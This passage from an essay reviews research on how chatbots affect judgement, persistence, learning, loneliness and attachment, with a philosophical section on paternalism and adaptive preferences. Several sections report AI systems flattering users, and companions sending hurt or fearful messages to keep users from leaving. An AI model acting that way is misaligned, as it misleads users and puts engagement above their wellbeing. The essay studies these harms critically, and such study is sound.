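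Participants could have made less extreme choices without judging better for themselves. If a chatbot gives everyone the same sensible answer and they all adopt it, their choices will converge even though nobody has weighed the options. The accuracy scores show that the advice was good, but not whether participants would have done better or worse on a similar decision a month later without it. Participants also became more confident in their choices, both on questions with a correct answer and on matters of preference, where nobody could tell whether the confidence was justified.

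None of the 30 decisions required anyone to admit treating a friend badly. People are usually glad to learn of a miscalculation in a tax bill before they submit it, so they accept correction more easily there than in a quarrel.

### How much flattery people want

Conlon and Schwardmann's results also complicate premise 3, because their participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less keen to use it again. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot on a personal matter, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, saying it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

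A likely explanation is that people want some validation, but only up to a point, and want more when the subject is personal. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that existing models already flatter users about as much as users like. They also sent their opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear sign that newer ones are more sycophantic. So the market may not make chatbots steadily more flattering. But Premise 3 requires only that people like more flattery than is good for them, and in personal conflicts that seems to be true.

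### Following a chatbot's advice

People also give up some of their own judgement if they do whatever a chatbot suggests. In the largest trial of this, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited 2,302 people in Britain (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most spent twenty minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies.

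Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received advice. Among those who had discussed a problem, the share was 77.7% when the chatbot had information about the person and 73.6% when it did not. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% said they had done what it suggested.

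The advice made little difference to how people felt. Immediately afterwards, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups felt the same. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. The advice may have helped both groups, or people who were ready to change something may have been more likely both to act and to feel better. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) also found no lasting benefit from chatbots that seek a relationship with the user, which raised people's mood only briefly.

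These results are less alarming than the first figure suggests. Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice, and they may have wanted to look cooperative. Much of the advice may have been obvious and sound, and acting on sound advice is not a failure of judgement. But participants were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, so they weren't just doing what they had already planned. By Mill's standard, they exercised their judgement if they saw why the advice was good, which the trial didn't test. The trial also had no group who took the same problem to a friend, so it can't show whether people defer to AI more than to each other.

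The chatbot in this trial was an ordinary assistant with instructions from the researchers and an extra filter for harmful advice. Nobody had tuned it to bring participants back. Any competent adviser who is free and answers at once might have as much influence. Engagement tuning would add to the danger mainly by changing which advice people got.

### What happens when the help stops

Sustaining effort is the easiest of the three capacities to test, because researchers can give people an AI assistant, take it away and measure what they can still do. In the best-known early study, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high school students in Turkey GPT-4, a model from 2023, for mathematics practice. The students did better while they had it. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reports that on a later exam without it, those who had used it freely did worse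 than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed most of the harm. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that this doesn't show the hints taught students more than they would have learned without AI.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, then tested whether people also give up sooner. In their first experiment, 354 American adults worked on fraction problems, and some of the participants could use GPT-5. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a user could type "answer?" and get one. After twelve problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had lost the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for those who had never had it.

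The researchers point out a flaw in this comparison. They had excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the first twelve problems, but people with the AI could pass that check by copying, so the AI group kept more people who were weak at fractions. In a second experiment with 667 people, the researchers checked everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The AI group still skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The researchers also report lower performance and more giving up after AI help with reading comprehension.

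The averages conceal large differences in how people in the second experiment used the AI.

| How people said they used the AI | Number of people | Problems solved alone | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| They had no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as those who had no AI. But people chose how to use the AI, so the table can't prove that asking for answers caused the worse results. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but those who chose not to get answers from the AI were presumably more interested in learning fractions.

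Liu and colleagues suggest that AI teaches people to expect immediate answers, which makes them less willing to struggle. Lack of practice and weak incentives could explain the fraction results almost as well. People who copied eleven answers had practised less than people who worked out eleven problems, so they would have found the last three harder. They also had little reason to persist, because the researchers paid them the same whatever they did.

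### An ordinary chatbot that helped students learn

A more encouraging trial comes from Middlebury College in the United States. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use any AI tool they liked, and the researchers gave them an ordinary ChatGPT account. All the students then took a test, and a week later they took another and wrote a second essay. None of the students had help with the tests or the second essay.

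Students who had been free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they still scored 3.9 points higher, with the others averaging 50%, and they also wrote better essays unaided. They had spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching, and they enjoyed the work more. Most of those who used AI had it explain things or otherwise worked alongside it, and only 9% mainly had it write for them. That group handed in better essays on the day, but the advantage was gone in the essays they wrote alone a week later.

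How people could use the time they saved probably explains much of the contrast with the fraction experiments. Someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem finishes sooner and can do something else. The Middlebury students couldn't leave early, and their pay depended on how well they performed, so they could put the effort they saved on writing into understanding the topic. On an ordinary evening, nobody pays Dana to learn or keeps her at her desk, so if a chatbot saves her twenty minutes, she may well spend them watching television.

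Studies of people at work also show mixed results, according to Contractor and Reyes. Software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without it. An AI tool for drafting patents improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps only the senior lawyers could see what was good in a draft and learn from it.

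### Tutors that make students work

Some developers build AI tutors to ask questions instead of giving answers. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of one such tutor with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils who had its help solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. The human tutors praised the questions it drafted for pupils, and some learned teaching methods from it. The trial was small and Google was testing its own model, but human tutoring is a demanding comparison.

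*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, which the study defined in advance as a difference of less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The AI tutors needed little design, since each used one prompt to plan lessons and another to teach. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* also cites a university physics course in which a purpose-built AI tutor did better than classes designed to keep students active.

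AI help therefore doesn't have to weaken people. The same model can teach someone or do the work for her, depending on its instructions and what she asks for. Nobody in these learning experiments had tuned a chatbot for engagement, and the one that gave out answers to fraction problems was being helpful in the ordinary sense.

Engagement matters more when people choose between products. When Liu and colleagues' participants could have either answers or hints, 61% mainly asked for answers. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* cites a survey of American science and engineering students in which 46% used AI as a shortcut to answers and 54% used it to support their own reasoning. A tutor that makes people work would lose many of those who want answers to a rival that doesn't. It might keep those who want support for their reasoning, since the Middlebury students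 learned more and enjoyed themselves more. For intellectual effort, then, premise 3 is true of some users and false of others, depending partly on whether they came to learn something or to get something finished.

### When saved effort costs something worth keeping

Most of the effort that chatbots save is no loss. Dana's chatbot found the budget line she had entered twice, and skipping the search did her character no harm. She will have software at work for the rest of her career, and an hour on the building site is a better use of her time.

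Saving effort does harm Dana if that effort maintained an ability she will need when she can't hand the task over. To manage a project, she has to sense when a figure is implausible, both to catch the chatbot's mistakes and to answer clients' questions about costs in meetings. After fifteen years of budgets, she probably won't lose that sense quickly. Her trainee, who has never balanced a budget by hand, may never acquire it. The patent lawyers' results fit this difference, so companies might reasonably give the tool to experienced staff and withhold it from beginners.

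Apologies and hard personal decisions meet the same test more clearly, because much of their value lies in Dana making them herself. So does persistence. If AI help made people less persistent in general, the harm would go far beyond fractions, because almost everything difficult takes persistence. But Liu and colleagues measured whether people gave up only minutes after the AI was taken away, on the same kind of problem. A better study would give one group an assistant that supplies answers and another group one that makes them try first. After several months, both groups would be asked to do something hard and unrelated, such as learning a piece of music or writing a difficult letter by hand. If the group that had been given answers gave up sooner, the assistant would have changed something closer to their character.

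## Effects on attachment, loneliness and ties with other people

Dana may wait a week for a friend to answer an apology, while her chatbot answers in seconds. If she comes to prefer company that never keeps her waiting, she may get worse at tolerating friction with other people, one of the capacities that growth depends on. Researchers have hardly measured that capacity directly, but they have measured how attached people become to a chatbot, how lonely they feel and how much they see other people.

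Lonely people are more likely to seek company from a chatbot, so a survey showing that chatbot users are lonely doesn't establish whether chatbots made them lonely. Several trials now avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different chatbots.

### Making one chatbot warmer or colder

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* describes two trials from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute that come closest to testing the tuning itself. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied the strength of a single model's relationship-seeking behavior toward its users.

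They did this with a steering vector. While a language model processes a message, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. The activations h become h + λv, where v is the steering vector and λ is a number the researchers choose. The sign of λ determines which of two opposite directions the replies shift in.

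To find the vector, the team had language models write nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, one that seeks a relationship with the user and one that avoids it. A relationship-seeking reply might joke, express feelings, claim to have lived through something similar or show a personal interest in the user. The team adjusted v until adding it made such replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. They then applied v to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as Meta had released it, and at +1 it was warmest.

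Written instructions can also make a chatbot warm or cold, but users can undo this by asking for a different manner. When simulated users did so halfway through a conversation, models under written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. On a sycophancy test, the model's score rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used. People who got a warmer chatbot therefore probably got a more flattering one too, and the trials can't show which of the two affected them. This matters less for judging commercial products, where warmth and flattery tend to occur together.

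### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, whom the researchers recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about nine in ten stayed to the end. Chance decided which setting each person got, whether they discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. (Memory made little difference to most results.)

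The table compares people who had the two warmer settings with people who had the two colder ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot is likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot is helpful | +0.2 (no reliable difference) |
| It understands me and I feel connected to it | +10.3 |
| I am sad that this week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
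| I rely on it for problems or have acted on what it told me | +2.7 |
| It is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| I am likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5. People liked the warmest version less, perhaps because a machine that claims a life story starts to seem creepy. A company that raised the warmth until its users' ratings stopped improving would therefore end up near the setting at which users also become most attached, even if it didn't intend to. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and a typical model from 2025 sat at roughly +0.3 on the scale of the vector.

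### Wanting and liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure people take in an experience, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two normally go together, but a gambler may still want to bet long after he has stopped enjoying it.

In the trial, people initially rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people found the warm versions slightly less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about two points a week across all the settings, and faster with the warmer chatbots.

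In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' sense of being understood declined from week to week, and it declined faster with the warmer chatbots. Kirk and colleagues think a deepening friendship should make people feel more understood, so they reject the comparison with human relationships, in which attachment also often outlasts excitement without being considered a disorder.

The evidence on wanting is weaker than the evidence on liking. It rests mainly on one question about sadness, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The researchers also fixed the timetable, so participants could not show wanting in the most obvious way, by using the chatbot too much.

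The researchers also sorted participants by their individual trends, and 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Chance alone would put 25% of people in this group if the two trends were unrelated and each was as likely to rise as to fall, so the comparison between settings is more informative. Warmer chatbots put about one extra person in 23 into the group, and the combination of a warm chatbot and personal topics, which is what companion apps sell, put in about one extra person in 11.

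At the end, participants could choose to spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Warmer chatbots did not get more goodbyes overall than colder ones, because people also said goodbye quite often to the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% at the other settings.

### No better and no worse off

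Talking to a warmer chatbot for four weeks changed neither emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing) nor social health (loneliness and contact with family and friends). People who spent the month discussing personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who debated policy.

In the second trial, another 1,506 people had one conversation and came back about a month later. Compared with them, the people who debated policy every weekday had improved, and the people who discussed their feelings were about the same. The gap therefore seems to reflect a benefit from debating policy more than harm from personal conversations. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, so this comparison is less reliable than those within each trial.

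The second trial also shows that repeated use matters. A single conversation with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect a month later on whether people meant to seek AI companionship or how far they believed AI systems to be conscious. That belief rose by about five points out of 100 after a month with the warmer versions.

These results partly support premise 3 (that what engages people differs from what helps them grow). The manner that people preferred, and that made them more attached, had no measurable benefit beyond a brief lift in mood. But it also did them no measurable harm, and their ties with other people did not weaken. The most relevant finding for premise 4 (that a main interlocutor shapes character lastingly) is that a month of warmth from the AI changed what people intended to seek next. The researchers measured those intentions on the last day, so the change may have faded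 within weeks. Participants also talked to the AI for ten minutes a day on a set schedule, far less than a devoted user of a companion app chooses to.

### A more engaging voice

Researchers at MIT, including Maes and Pataranutaporn, ran a similar trial with colleagues at OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice, which was more expressive in tone and content. They also randomly assigned each person to follow daily prompts on personal topics, follow daily prompts on impersonal topics or talk about whatever they liked.

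The engaging voice increased use to 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. But people who had the voice ended the month slightly less lonely than people who had text, by 0.03 points on a four-point scale, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.11 points on a five-point scale.

This is weaker evidence for engaging design than it seems, because the analysis compared people who had spent equal amounts of time with the chatbot. It therefore leaves out any harm an engaging voice does by keeping people talking for longer. When Fang and colleagues let the effect of the voices vary with time spent, the advantages of both voices shrank as daily use rose.

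The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers took account of how lonely people had been at the start, so the heavy users' loneliness can't be explained by their having been lonelier all along. But the researchers didn't assign people to heavy use. If a man's marriage broke down in the second week, he would probably talk to the chatbot more and also be lonelier at the end, even if the chatbot hadn't contributed to his loneliness.

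On average, participants' loneliness fell a little, and so did the time they spent with other people. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the weather could have caused these changes.

The two trials seem to disagree about personal conversations, but they used different comparisons. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than people who debated policy, by 8.6 points out of 100. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who discussed personal matters were slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent than people who could talk about anything. People who can choose their topics may well turn, unprompted, to the ones that attach them to the chatbot.

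*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a small trial that included people without a chatbot. It assigned 183 people to spend 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The trial found that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A trial of this size could easily miss a modest effect, but the results give some reason to doubt that companions are inherently addictive.

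### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots affect people's ties with others by taking the chatbots away. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, they recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They blocked more than thirty AI assistants on participants' browsers, for two weeks in one group and a single day in the other.

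People who went without AI conversation partners for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. Their working hours didn't change. Their mood and general wellbeing didn't change either, which is consistent with the other trials.

Two weeks after getting AI back, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also reported a stronger sense of competence and autonomy, two of the three needs in Deci and Ryan's theory. Neither of these two differences had appeared at the end of the fortnight without it. About three in ten participants skipped this last survey, so the follow-up results are less certain than the earlier ones.

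The trial is surprising because hardly any of these people had been using ChatGPT as a companion. For 84% of them, the most frequent use was getting things done, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3% of the topics in their conversations. Some wrote that during the fortnight they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have put to the AI. In Dana's case, the budget may matter more than the message to her friend, because if she had taken the budget to a colleague, they might have gone on to talk about the colleague's new baby.

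However, only 8% of the written answers mentioned turning to people for help in this way, and 42% described little or no change in social life. Participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have expected to become more sociable without AI. Others attributed the improvement to spending less time on their devices. Comparing them with people who gave up some other kind of screen time for two weeks would show how much of the effect comes from giving up AI specifically.

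If the finding holds up, it weakens the link between this harm and engagement tuning. An assistant that people use only for practical questions, and that nobody has tuned to be lovable, could still leave them with less company because it answers well. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, but those who used it for more minutes a day did not benefit more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the assistant gradually becomes part of people's routines. Tuning for return visits would presumably speed that up, though the trial didn't test this.

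Someone may see more people and still be unable to bear friction with them, keeping easy company and dropping anyone who complains. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is more relevant here. It found that sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying. People can find something effortful and keep doing it, so this is not yet a loss of character, though one would expect to see it shortly before such a loss.

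### Do companions make people lonely?

The trials mostly studied ordinary assistants and ordinary users. People deeply involved with a companion app appear mainly in surveys, which can't separate cause from effect.

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.ai, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Only 12% said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "partner". Those who used the app mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than the rest. The gap was wider among people who used it more intensely and among those who confided in their chatbot more, whereas confiding in human friends usually goes with feeling better.

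The researchers give two explanations for the gap. Leaning on a chatbot may build a habit of turning to it instead of people, or unhappy people may look for a companion and tell it more. The second explanation is easy to believe because the most confiding chats included suicidal thoughts and painful childhoods, and the app can't have caused the painful childhoods.

Public accounts of this research have been more negative than its data. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) quotes Zhang comparing the chatbots to a "social snack", and reports that intense use was linked to poor wellbeing among people with few friends. In the paper, people who used Character.ai more intensely had *higher* wellbeing on average, and its figures show that this link was stronger among people with smaller social networks. The link between companionship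 and low wellbeing was about the same regardless of network size. So companions didn't seem to make up for a lack of friends, but the paper has no evidence that friendless users fare worst from them.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.ai users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots most intensely at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship at the follow-up. How much people used the chatbots at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing at the follow-up, but the study found an indirect link through time spent with other people. Users who were more involved with chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing.

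That path is real but very weak. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a loss of roughly 0.02 standard deviations, too small for anyone to notice in herself. The same survey measured all three, so the order could be the reverse, and someone who loses touch with her friends may then turn to a chatbot.

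*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports a larger survey, which followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who began using chatbots more for company later felt lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. Loneliness and chatbot use may well each increase the other, but the finding that chatbot use predicts loneliness depends on the questionnaire, so it is weak evidence that companions cause loneliness. The paper also includes a caution about interpreting the results.

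Finland's HIIT research institute also reports on a study led by Aalto University and covering two years, in *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. The study found that AI companions comforted users in the short term but later drew them away from important human relationships.

The research reported in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) doesn't establish the trade-off in its headline. It measured what students expected an AI companion to do to them, and none of them had used one over time. In one experiment, 167 students read a scenario about a chatbot that was either emotionally intelligent or robotic, then answered questions about their wellbeing. A further experiment with 350 students was similar, but some imagined the chatbot sitting beside them in augmented reality. Students who read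 about the emotionally intelligent chatbot expected to feel better and to want less contact with other people.

### When a companion changes or never leaves

People who do become attached face a risk that human friendship doesn't carry, because a company can change their companion overnight. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play from its app. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recall in *The AI Amplifier Effect* that moderators of a Replika forum posted suicide hotlines, and that users described grief much like that of losing a human partner. The company later restored the feature for existing users. Such grief shows that the attachment is real, whatever one thinks of its object. The attachment also gives the company power over the user, who has to stay a customer to keep the companion she knows.

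The opposite problem is that a relationship with a companion has no natural end, which *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists as one of eighteen traits that might do harm. The paper quotes a Replika user who knew his companion was a program, but stopped talking to her for a day because he could not work out how to make sure she would be all right after he was gone. Other users have felt guilty about deleting an account, and some companions made this worse with messages saying they were hurt or afraid, similar to the pleas some send when a user says goodbye.

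For each trait, Knox and colleagues suggest possible causes and possible harms. The causes include tuning for engagement and design that serves only what a user wants at the moment, like handing a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit. Knox and colleagues count something as a harm only if the person would have been better off without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one. This test is fair, and stricter than most criticism of companions, which tends to compare them with an attentive human friend whom the user may not have. They acknowledge that the links they draw are mostly hypotheses, and trials so far have tested only a few.

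One promising proposal for ending a relationship with an AI companion draws on the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s. A Tamagotchi died if a child neglected it, which distressed children, but some grew up, found a partner and moved out. A companion could likewise be designed to require less attention from its user over time, though a company whose revenue depends on return visits has little reason to build one.

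### Company for people who have nobody else

The case for companions begins with people who lack human company. Walter, an invented example, is 86 and rarely leaves his flat. His wife and friends are dead, his poor hearing makes phone calls difficult, and a carer comes for twenty minutes in the morning. In the evening he talks to a companion about the ships he used to build. It asks good questions, even when he describes the same launch twice. No one else would have visited at that hour, so the companion isn't displacing human contact. Fang and colleagues cite research linking chronic loneliness to a nearly 30% higher risk of death, so even modest relief for people like Walter could do a lot of good.

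Companions may also help people practise for conversations with others. Someone who has never told a partner that she felt hurt could say it first to a machine, where a clumsy attempt won't hurt the relationship. Pang and colleagues cite research in which companions supported people through social anxiety or the aftermath of a bad relationship, and in which some users became less depressed or less suicidal. A few may carry the confidence over to their dealings with people. In the trial with the word games, people who wanted to connect with others tended to see the companion as more human, and those who saw it that way reported more improvement in their dealings with real people. These were self-reports, and the trial found no overall effect, but the result is hopeful for that group.

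Although practice with a companion can teach someone to find the words, it can't teach the hardest part, which is staying in the conversation when the other person reacts badly. Arguing with a companion that always ends up agreeing is like practising tennis against someone who hits every ball back to one's racket. Beginners should start that way, but a coach would soon make the practice harder.

Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language community who were in romantic relationships with an AI. They concluded that the AI amplifies the state a person is already in. This would explain why some users do well and others do badly with the same product. It also fits the surveys, where the purpose of use mattered more than the amount. But the idea is hard to test because it fits every outcome, and interviewing only people who were still in these relationships probably missed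 those who had left because theirs went wrong.

The psychologist Paul Bloom objects to relief itself. He argues that loneliness is a signal that prompts people to change. On this view it works like hunger, and dulling the feeling without meeting the need doesn't help the person. Dana's unease about her friend's silence is unpleasant, but it is also what would most likely make her call. If forty minutes with the chatbot settles her each night, she may never call.

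But loneliness is only useful as a signal to someone who can act on it. Walter can't bring his dead friends back, and he learns nothing new from being lonely. For him, loneliness is closer to chronic pain, which doctors treat without worrying that they are masking a warning sign. It would be cruel to withhold comfort from him so that he could learn from his loneliness.

Both arguments seem right about the people they fit. Only the difficulty of telling these people apart keeps Bloom's from being decisive. A man of 30 who has been rejected several times may be sure that nobody will ever want him, and be wrong. An AI companion can't easily tell which group a user belongs to, and tuning it for return visits doesn't reward it for finding out.

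In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm chatbots improved people's mood for a short while after each conversation but didn't relieve their loneliness over a period of weeks. If they had, they might well have been muting the signal Bloom describes. The result still leaves room for a narrower version of Bloom's worry. People tend to ring a friend on a bad evening, and a lift in mood that lasts only that evening could be enough to stop them.

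### Children and adolescents

Almost none of this evidence is about children. Kirk and colleagues studied only adults, the 2025 Character.ai surveys covered adults, and the average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial was 40. Yet a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, found that about three quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Knox and colleagues and *Living with AI Companions* both cite this survey.

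Adults may get out of practice at repairing friendships, while adolescents may never learn how. Dana had thirty years of quarrels and reconciliations before she started using a chatbot, so she has something to fall back on if she stops practising. A girl of 13 is having her first serious quarrels now, and she learns from them that a friend can be furious on Monday and sit next to her on Thursday. If a chatbot comforts her enough that she never goes back to the friend, she doesn't learn this. A small effect in adults therefore doesn't show that the effect in children is small.

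Children are also less able to judge what a product is doing to them, and companies have not been careful with them. Knox and colleagues note that Meta's internal rules explicitly allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" exchanges with children, and that xAI put a sexually explicit companion into an app reportedly rated suitable for 12-year-olds at the time. Another company sells talking soft toys for children as young as three, who can't be expected to know that the toy doesn't love them.

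Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of romantic conversation with a chatbot on Character.ai. His family sued the company. The lawsuit's claims are allegations, and a single death can't show how often this happens or what else was going on in his life. The case does show that a young teenager can become absorbed in such a relationship for months, and it helped bring about new parental controls.

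Some adolescents have good reasons to want a listener who isn't a person they know. Knox and colleagues mention simple voice assistants that help autistic teenagers. A boy who is afraid to tell anyone at home what is wrong may get his first sensible advice from a chatbot. Whether that helps him depends largely on whether the chatbot steers him towards a teacher or a doctor, or he tells no one else.

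No ethics board is likely to let researchers assign 13-year-olds to a warm companion for a year. But Zhao and colleagues' method could work with teenagers who already use one and whose parents agree, because it only takes the companion away. After a month or two, the researchers could ask the teenagers and their friends how many quarrels the teenagers had had and how many they had made up.

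## Who may judge when the influence changes what people want

Few people object when a parent keeps a romantic chatbot away from a child of 13. But Dana is an adult, and anyone who tells her that ten years of evening conversations have stunted her should expect to hear that it is none of their business. Adults choose their own friends, newspapers and churches, all of which change them, and no authority judges the results. Dana knows more about those evenings than any critic does, and if she tires of her chatbot, she can switch to a rival tonight, as its maker knows.

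The reply to this view is premise 5, that users' choices won't correct the harm because the influence changes what they choose. This premise needs careful testing, because critics who may dismiss people's contentment whenever they dislike its cause can dismiss almost any contentment.

### Mill's case for leaving adults alone

Mill gives the classic defence of Dana's position in *On Liberty*, where he calls the individual sovereign "over his own body and mind". He argues that society may use force or the pressure of public opinion against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". A law that banned agreeable chatbots for adults would be paternalism, which means interfering with people or steering them for their own good without their consent. Mill would oppose such a law even if it improved their characters.

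But he objects to compulsion, not to criticism. He thinks people should warn, argue with and plead with a friend who is harming himself. Dana's sister can therefore tell Dana that she has become hard to talk to, and a researcher can publish evidence that the same thing is happening to thousands of others.

Mill's principle also does little to justify what the company does. If it tunes replies so that Dana comes back, it is steering her too, for its own good instead of hers and usually without telling her. It can't entirely avoid influencing her, because every chatbot has some manner and someone at the company chooses it. But asking the company to choose a different manner doesn't limit Dana's right to use whatever she likes.

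Mill valued liberty partly for what it does to people. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, points out that he drew on "a Greek ideal of self-development" and compared human nature to a tree that needs to grow on all sides. She also notes that he tied this ideal to what people want, since he thought people who had tried both liberty and its absence would prefer liberty. This way of settling such questions works only if trying both options does not change the judge much, and ten years with a chatbot may do so.

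### When wants follow circumstances

In a fable by Aesop, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fox to raise a problem for anyone who judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, because he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, calls such a want an adaptive preference, one that a person forms by adjusting to the options she has. The preface to a later edition adds that if people's preferences adapted to anything, whatever anyone did would satisfy them, so satisfaction would give no guidance.

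The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they were far more discontented, pressed the local government for clean water and electricity, and wouldn't have gone back. Nussbaum also cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta, discussed by the economist Amartya Sen. In it, 45.6% of the widowers called their health ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows, who as a group were particularly short of food and care.

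Some philosophers argue instead that the women would always have preferred clean water but didn't know they could have it, so they lacked information rather than good preferences. They add that people who have come to like poor conditions are often still better off getting what they now like. This second point applies to Dana. If she now finds the chatbot the best company she has, taking it away could make her miserable, whatever one thinks of how she came to feel that way.

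Adapting is also often sensible. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she doesn't regret giving that up. *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (Bruckner 2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. Nussbaum concludes that to distinguish her case from that of a medieval peasant who never hopes for political equality, Elster must say which goods people are entitled to, which include food for widows but not a career in opera.

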